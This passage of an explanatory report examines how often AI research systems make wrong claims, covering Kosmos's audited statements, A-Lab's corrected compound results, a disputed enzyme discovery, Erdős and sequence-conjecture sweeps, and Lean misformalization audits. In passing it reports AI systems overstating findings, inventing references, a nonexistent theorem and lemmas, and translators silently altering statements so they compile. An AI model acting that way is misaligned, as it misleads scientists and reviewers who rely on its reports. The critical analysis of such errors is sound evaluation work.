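The experts could confirm a data-analysis statement by getting the same result from the same data, but this mainly tests the calculation. They could confirm a literature statement by finding it in a paper, which means it was already known. Most of what is new in a report is in the interpretations, which propose what causes a pattern or why it matters.

An interpretation can fail because the analysis or reading behind it is wrong, or because it does not follow from them. Mitchener and colleagues think the low score is probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that it made claims that were too strong.

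The test may have made new interpretations harder to support. A truly new interpretation doesn't appear in the literature, so a judge who couldn't confirm it from data had little other evidence for it. Some of the eight refuted interpretations may therefore be true. Agreement with existing papers makes an explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, so some of the 11 supported interpretations may be false.

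The overall figure reflects little of this because fewer than a fifth of the statements were interpretations. Overall accuracy would still have been 69% if the judges had refuted all 19 interpretations, and it would have been 87% if they had supported them all.

A scientist usually wants to know whether a whole discovery holds up, but the accuracy of individual statements can't show how often the main conclusion is right. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that each discovery narrative contains 25 claims. At an error rate of 20.6%, about five of them would be wrong, and if errors were independent, only 0.3% of narratives would be free of errors. Many errors would be in minor details, so a discovery could still hold up despite them.

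### The seven showcased discoveries

Selection affects the paper's seven discoveries more than its 102 statements. The discoveries came from seven runs, which by the paper's averages would have produced at least 21 discovery narratives. Preliminary runs for three of the seven had given different results depending on how people prepared the data, and the paper does not show those results. Like other selected successes, these discoveries can't be used to calculate a success rate.

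People also edited the output for one discovery, the sixth. Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. The team thought the earlier report was more cohesive, so they wrote new titles and summaries based on it and generated a final report from those. The team disclosed this in the methods section.

| Discovery | What the paper presents it as | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
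| 1. Brain chemistry during cooling | Reproduction of a then-unpublished finding | Comparison with the human analysis |
| 2. Humidity and solar cells | Reproduction of a preprint's findings | Comparison with the human analysis |
| 3. Connections between neurons | Reproduction of a public preprint's findings | Comparison with the preprint |
| 4. A protein and heart fibrosis | New support for an existing finding | Human analysis of the same data |
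| 5. A gene variant and diabetes | New support for an existing finding | Other public databases |
| 6. Timing of changes in Alzheimer's disease | New method of analysis | Repeated runs and a second dataset |
| 7. Vulnerable neurons in ageing | New finding | Repeated runs and two other datasets |

The first three are the clearest tests of correctness, because people already had an answer to compare with. In the first, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to the human ones. The third is a less clear test because the preprint was already public, so the model might have learned the answer in training. Mitchener and colleagues reran Kosmos with models trained before the preprint appeared and got the same main results. Kosmos still made mistakes in this case, including wrongly rejecting the idea that the distributions had a similar shape across species. But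 reproducing a known result provides no evidence about how often new claims are right.

In the fourth discovery, Kosmos drew a doubtful explanation from a sound calculation. Kosmos and the human researchers each identified 32 proteins that might affect heart fibrosis, a kind of scarring. They agreed on 31, and both ranked the protein SOD2 first. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant alters SOD2 levels by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. Current databases contain no predicted binding site for that molecule there. The team still considers some regulation of this kind possible, and laboratory tests were under way when the paper came out in November 2025.

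The seventh is the one the paper calls a novel clinical discovery. It concerns neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that genes for enzymes called flippases become less active there with age. It proposed that the neurons then display a molecule on their surface that prompts immune cells to remove them.

To check this, the team asked the data-analysis agent that Kosmos uses to test the claim. All five runs on the original data supported it, as did all five on mouse data from another laboratory and four of five on human data. Because the second mouse dataset came from a different laboratory, it is useful evidence that the pattern in gene activity is real. Five runs of one agent on one dataset are much weaker evidence than five separate studies, because the runs can all repeat the same mistake. None of the datasets measured whether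 the surface molecule appeared or whether immune cells removed the neurons. Testing that would take a different experiment.

### An outside audit of three hypotheses

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who had no part in the Kosmos paper, tested three other hypotheses from the system, all about how cells or patients respond to radiation. Their paper, *When AI Does Science*, compared each hypothesis with results from randomly chosen genes in the same data. It classified one as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false.

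The hypothesis they called false was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. The correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. However, the test used only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance 8% of the time. A rank test on these data therefore could not have confirmed the hypothesis at the usual 5% standard. The result is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, so "unsupported" would be a safer verdict than "false".

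The uncertain hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The 12 genes ranked patients better than 98% of random gene sets, but 37% of the random sets showed at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the 12 genes mainly reflect how fast cells divide, as many other sets of genes would.

The supported hypothesis was about CDO1, a gene whose activity before radiation correlated strongly with part of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes correlated as strongly, but that is still 39 equally good candidates that a search through all 10,000 would find. Kosmos had picked CDO1 after analysing the same dataset, and the test does not correct for that search. Automated research systems generally have this selection problem. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that an ideal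 test would use new data.

If their verdicts are correct, the error rate among the three hypotheses is between 33% and 67%, depending on whether the uncertain one is true. The hypothesis about CDO1 also named a second gene, OGT, which did no better than many random genes. Counting the two genes separately gives four claims, two of which failed, and an error rate between 50% and 75%. Either way, the sample is too small to give a base rate for Kosmos.

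### A-Lab's 41 compounds

Kosmos works only with existing data, but A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, could make the materials it was testing. Software chose the recipes and interpreted the products, and robots carried out the experiments. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei et al., November 2023) reported the results. Its original abstract, still available on the index QxMD, listed 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days.

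A-Lab's software used X-ray diffraction to identify each product. X-rays scattered by a crystalline powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and the software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target. The method is fast, but different arrangements of the same elements can produce very similar patterns, and a powder may contain several compounds.

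Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the published data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis of diffraction patterns was unreliable and that the predictions did not account for disorder. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regular positions, while in a real powder the metals might be mixed at random across those positions. The mixed version has the predicted elements in the predicted proportions, but it can be a material that chemists already know.

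Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally replied in *Author Correction* in 2026, more than two years after their original paper. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers chosen by the journal assessed the results. The correction confirms the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and classifies the other four as inconclusive from diffraction alone. It also removes one compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, that had been in the training data by mistake.

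| | Original paper, 2023 | After the correction, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds counted as made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate per target | 71% | 63% |
| Reported successes now inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Stated meaning of novelty | "Novel compounds" | New to the prediction platform |

The corrected number of targets comes from the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The four inconclusive compounds may or may not be present in A-Lab's powders, so the identification error rate for the 40 is between 0% and 10%. Experiments with other methods might settle these cases, but reanalysing the same patterns probably won't.

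The authors conceded more about novelty. They wrote that readers had misinterpreted the original claims, by which they meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel". The correction does not include the number of the 36 compounds that were new to science.

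A robot can therefore succeed in making a compound that isn't new. If the compound is missing from the robot's database but appears in a chemistry paper from 1970, an engineer testing the robot would count a success, while a chemist who had expected a new material would count an error. A-Lab's error rate is at most 10% for the claim that the robot made the reported compound. For the claim that the compound was new to science, the rate is 100% if Leeman and colleagues are right.

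Other AI systems that predict materials but don't make them have faced the same objection. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that candidates from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals, were new, credible and useful all at once. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that the model MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

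### When the earlier work is unpublished

A chemist can search databases and old journals to check whether a material is new, as mathematicians search for earlier proofs of supposedly new theorems. Neither search can find unpublished work, and in science a group may spend years on a finding before publishing it.

Anthropic announced such a finding in September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, and said its model had made it with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent found a series of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

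The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, which Anthropic named ART. Anthropic claimed novelty for the wider system, including the repeats and a second protein. It did not know what the system does, and its preprint had not been peer reviewed.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before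 the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Both sides could be telling the truth. Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself, so two searches of the same public evidence could have led to the same result.

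Whether the claim was wrong depends on what "novel" means. If it means absent from the published record, Mestre's drafts do not refute the claim. If it means that nobody had found the system before, and Mestre's account is accurate, the claim was false when Anthropic made it, and no literature search could have revealed that. Whether Claude worked independently is a separate question, which outsiders could answer only with Anthropic's training and access records. Neither question affects whether the repeats and the second protein exist.

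The measured rate of rediscovery also depends on publicity, because unpublished earlier work usually becomes known only when the person who did it hears about the AI claim and objects. Mestre was responding to an announcement from a major company. If an AI system repeats someone's unpublished result in a little-read preprint, that person may never find out, and the claim will continue to count as new.

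## How the error rate varies with the field and the ease of checking

The table gives the disclosed counts for each case. A claim is treated as correct if it passed the check used in that case. These checks range from a Lean proof to a re-examination of an X-ray pattern.

| Case | Posed | Claimed | Checked | Correct | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 literature search, 2025 | About 700 problems | 10 full solutions | 10 | 10 | 0 |
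| Gemini sweep, 2025 | 700 problems | 212 | 200 | 63, of which 13 as intended | 5 |
| Formal Erdős sweep, 2026 | 353 statements | At least 11 | At least 11 | 9 as intended | 9 |
| First Proof, second round | 10 problems for each of four systems | 35 | 35 | 17 | Not applicable |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems | Not disclosed (722 manuscripts published) | About 42% of main results, in Lean | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
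| OSS Scanner's reports to curl | Not disclosed | 45 | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, or 41 real bugs | Not disclosed |
| The AI Scientist v2, leakage test | 20 runs | Not disclosed | 20 runs, for the data used | 15 | Not applicable |
| Kosmos | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 102 statements | 81 | Not disclosed |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 targets | 40 compounds | 40 | 36 | Not disclosed |

Most of these rows can't be compared because they count different things, such as compounds, sentences in a report and proofs. Even within mathematics, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a benchmark score and a claim about an open problem are different achievements that don't belong on one scale.

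The Gemini sweep and First Proof both measured error rates over prose proofs graded by mathematicians. The rate was 68.5% of 200 proofs in the sweep and 51% of 35 in First Proof. If the true rates were equal, samples of these sizes would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time. First Proof's 35 answers also cover only ten problems, so the gap may well be due to chance.

Success rates per problem are easier to compare when one agent has tried two lists, or several models have tried the same list. DeepMind's formal agent resolved 2.5% of its Erdős statements but 9% of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Changing either the list or the model therefore changed the success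 rate about threefold. The 9% is slightly stricter than the newer models' figures because it includes only proofs that passed a human review of the Lean statement, which Adamczewski did not do.

### A checker lowers the published error rate

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 candidate claims, passing 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the error rate among the claims it passes depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 were correct.

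| Correct candidates | Correct claims passed | Wrong claims passed | Error rate before the check | Error rate after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 90% | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 99% | 84% |

The checker has a selection ratio of 5/95, so it divides the odds of error by 19 in every row. This makes the claims that pass fairly safe on easy questions, but on hard questions most of them are still wrong. If only 1% of candidates are correct, a checker that passes 95% of correct claims would have to pass no more than about one in 940 wrong claims to bring the error rate down to 10%.

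If the checker's mistakes were independent, running it twice would divide the odds of error by 19 twice, and the error rate in the last row would fall to 22%. But a language model that overlooks a gap in a proof will often overlook it again, and then the second check adds little.

By checking claims before publishing them, a company can publish fewer errors without having a better model. DeepMind published two sweeps of the Erdős list less than four months apart. The prose proofs in one had an error rate of 68.5%, while the Lean proofs in the other contained no invalid steps, even though the formal agent's failed drafts still relied on invented lemmas. Testing a suspected flaw before reporting it to curl has a similar effect.

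### People pose problems that they can check

Measured rates cover only the problems that people chose to pose, and people tend to choose ones that are easy to check. The 492 sequence conjectures came from a pool of 2,649. Gemini selected 500, with instructions to avoid famous problems and pick good candidates for automated proving, and the researchers excluded eight for technical reasons. If DeepMind's agent could have resolved none of the conjectures left out, its success rate on the whole pool would have been 1.7% instead of 9%.

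The selected conjectures are also less varied than one might expect from their number. According to Adamczewski, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so few people had probably tried to prove them.

Lean narrows the choice further. Researchers write the formal statements with Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which covers some fields much better than others. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that supplied the Erdős statements, acknowledges this bias. More than half of the collection's statements are in number theory and combinatorics. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent's successes are mostly in fields where Mathlib is mature.

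People who choose their own problems also favour the well-known lists. In the census of AI-assisted mathematics papers by Jin and colleagues, 14 of the 50 oldest problems with a claimed resolution are explicitly related to Erdős. A mathematician whose field has no such lists, or only a small Lean library, can learn little about its problems from these rates.

### Correcting for claims that nobody checked

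In a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described verification bias and a way to correct it. Doctors may give every patient a quick scan but do biopsies, which settle the diagnosis, mostly on patients whose scans look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the scan flags 70 of them. If every flagged patient has a biopsy but only one in ten of the others does, the biopsies will find all 70 flagged cases but only about three of the 30 that the scan missed. The scan will seem to catch 96% of cases (70 of 73) when it really catches 70%.

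The correction gives more weight to patients from groups that rarely had a biopsy. Each unflagged patient who had a biopsy counts as ten, so the three missed cases count as 30, and the estimate returns to 70%.

The same method works for AI claims. Suppose a system produces 200 short proofs and 800 long ones, and referees read 150 of the short proofs but only 50 of the long ones. They find errors in 20% of the short proofs they read and 60% of the long ones. The error rate among the 200 checked proofs is 30%. Weighting the two rates by the number of short and long proofs in the full set gives 52%.

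This correction assumes that, among proofs of similar length, which proofs the referees chose to read was unrelated to whether they were wrong. If the referees picked the long proofs that looked most promising, and 80% of the unread long ones are wrong, the true rate is 67%. The 200 verdicts would be the same in either case. Without any assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%.

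Weighting also requires some checked claims in every group. It can't give the error rate for all 700 responses in the Gemini sweep, because nobody reported grades for the 488 that the verifier didn't pass. Grading a random sample of even 50 of those would have made an estimate possible.

Nobody can translate a wrong proof into Lean without repairing it, so the formalized results in OpenAI's manuscripts are likely to be more reliable than the unformalized ones, even within the same field. Weighting by field would therefore make the unformalized results look more reliable than they are.

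### How often Lean statements miss the intended meaning

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Several recent audits have measured how often the formal statement differs from the problem.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into Lean and reviewed, then checked again with AI models. The audit in *Formal Conjectures* covered 100 statements, half of them established research results and the rest simpler. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested AI translations of 227 university-level statements. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), human judges assessed AI translations of competition problems.

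| Translations | Main translators | Share judged unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* | People, sometimes with AI tools | At least 14% |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals* | People | 22%, all corrected before release |
| 198 statements that compiled, from Zhang and colleagues | An AI agent | At least 27% |
| Competition problems in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | Herald, an AI translator | About 37% |

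An automated judge had put Herald's error rate at only 2.5%. Successful compilation is even weaker evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that the first five files from its AI translator all compiled because they were empty. Adding a rule against empty files led to other failures, such as files with definitions but no theorem.

Counting corrections doesn't give a reliable error rate either. The *Annals* paper reports 511 fixes for 3,604 statements in the Formal Conjectures collection, or 14%, while the collection's own paper reports 291 for 7,559, or 4%. The two papers must use different counting methods, and neither total includes undiscovered mistakes.

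Feedback from the compiler can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the feedback helped their agent produce more statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional statements failed their test of meaning. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, a student made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the program silently fixed it because the statement wouldn't otherwise compile.

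If a translator repairs a false lemma while converting an AI's prose proof into Lean, Lean may accept a valid argument that differs from the one in the paper. Audits of established theorems would miss most of this problem, because those theorems contain few false claims to repair.

### Why proofs of hard problems need the closest look

Most unfaithful statements don't lead to a false success. Of the 14 that the *Formal Conjectures* audit found, seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three weakened the intended claim.

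Even if few formal statements are weakened, they can account for a large share of a system's successes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 formal conjectures are accidentally easy, and a system resolves 60% of those but only 2% of the faithful ones. It will produce 18 proofs of easy misstatements and about 19 proofs of real conjectures, so 48% of its successes will be proofs of the wrong statement. As with the imperfect checker, this share falls as real successes become more common, and it would be 6% if the system could resolve 30% of the faithful conjectures.

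Misformalized statements also turn up in real collections. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results of automated provers "primarily reveals misformalizations". In the formal Erdős sweep, at least two of the 11 or more accepted proofs were for statements that people later changed. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which reports on a public mathematics competition, describes four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was correct and complete, one proved only partial results, and two had major issues and didn't formalize the theorem's statement.

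The sequence conjectures may be an exception, since they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. Adamczewski writes that a human reviewed all 44 conjectures that DeepMind's agent resolved and found no misformalizations. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't say whether any other proofs failed that review.

Lean also can't show that a result is new or interesting. *Formal Conjectures* keeps a fixed list of 100 statements that were marked as open. Seventeen have since been marked "solved", three of them because somebody found that the question was already settled in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five apparently new results from the Gemini sweep was interesting enough for a research paper of its own. Some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

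### When the checking program is unreliable

Some benchmarks avoid Lean by posing problems whose answer is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a short program can test. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of about 50 unsolved problems. In July 2026 it withdrew two because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", as Adamczewski and Bloom report. Missing correct solutions would make a system's success rate look too low.

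Programs can also accept answers that haven't been proved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that some of Epoch's programs accept strong numerical evidence in place of a full proof. HorizonMath, another benchmark of this kind, accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, and a language model is meant to reject answers that simply copy the number. According to the benchmark's own description, accepted formulas are best regarded as conjectures until someone proves them.

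Lean checkers also disagree, but less often. Adamczewski first credited Claude Opus 4.8 with 147 of the 492 sequence conjectures, then checked its submissions with a second program. The second program rejected its proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first program had rejected for lack of computing resources, so the total became 144.

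### How the mix of claims changes the average

An average error rate over several fields depends on the share of claims that comes from each. Suppose 10% of AI claims are wrong in one field and 60% in another. If 20 of every 100 claims come from the first field and 80 from the second, the overall error rate is 50%. If the proportions reverse, it falls to 20%, although the systems are no more accurate in either field.

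The overall error rate can fall even while the rate in every field rises. If the two error rates rose to 15% and 70% with the same change in proportions, the overall rate would fall from 50% to 26%. A company that shifts its publicity from biology to formal mathematics could report such an improvement in good faith.

Even within one system, Kosmos, the overall error rate depended on the mix of claims in the sample. The experts refuted 15.7% of its statements about data and literature and 42.1% of its interpretations. Interpretations made up 19% of the sample, so the overall error rate was 20.6%. If they had made up half of the sample, the rate would have been about 29%.

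Reporting a separate rate for each type of claim avoids the problem. Readers can then calculate an average for their own mix of claims, as long as each type is narrow enough that its claims are reasonably alike.

### Do error rates carry over between fields?

Mathematical claims can be checked the most conclusively, so their error rates might be used to estimate those in biology or chemistry. The argument for doing so is that the same models are used in all these fields and make some of the same mistakes, such as inventing sources. In First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a nonexistent theorem to a real paper, and earlier studies found that language models fabricated 30–69% of the biomedical references they wrote. Rediscovery is also common in several fields. It accounts for eight of the 13 good answers in the Gemini sweep and, if A-Lab's critics are right, for every compound that A-Lab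 made.

These examples are good evidence that the same kinds of mistakes occur in different fields, so a biologist has reason to check an AI's references and search for earlier work. They are much weaker evidence of how often the mistakes occur.

Even within mathematics, success rates vary too much for the rate on one set of problems to predict the rate on another. Adamczewski tested newer models on a random 100 of the sequence conjectures, with a budget of up to $200 for each conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43%. In FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each conjecture, neither model resolved any of the 68. Both tests required Lean proofs, so the main difference was the difficulty of the problems.

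The best comparison of error rates is again within Kosmos, because the same system wrote all the statements. Its interpretations were wrong nearly three times as often as its data analysis. If the statements were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The error rate of its data analysis would therefore be a poor guide to the error rate of its interpretations, even in the same report.

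The measured error rate can be higher in a field where claims are easier to check. Mathematicians rejected 68.5% of the proofs in the Gemini sweep, while the experts refuted 42% of Kosmos's interpretations, which are harder to judge conclusively than proofs. The mathematical questions may have been harder for the AI. This comparison counts against even the more cautious version of the argument, which treats the error rate in an easily checked field as a minimum for fields that are harder to check, although the Kosmos figures on their own fit it.

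Weak checks may also hide errors. If experts notice only 60% of wrong interpretations and never reject a correct one, a true error rate of 70% will appear as 42%. A field can look more reliable because its mistakes are harder to prove.

On this evidence, an error rate measured in one setting should apply to another only when the model, the difficulty of the questions and the checks before release are all similar. Changing the field usually changes at least two of these. A small random sample of claims from the new field estimates that field's error rate better than a large sample from mathematics.
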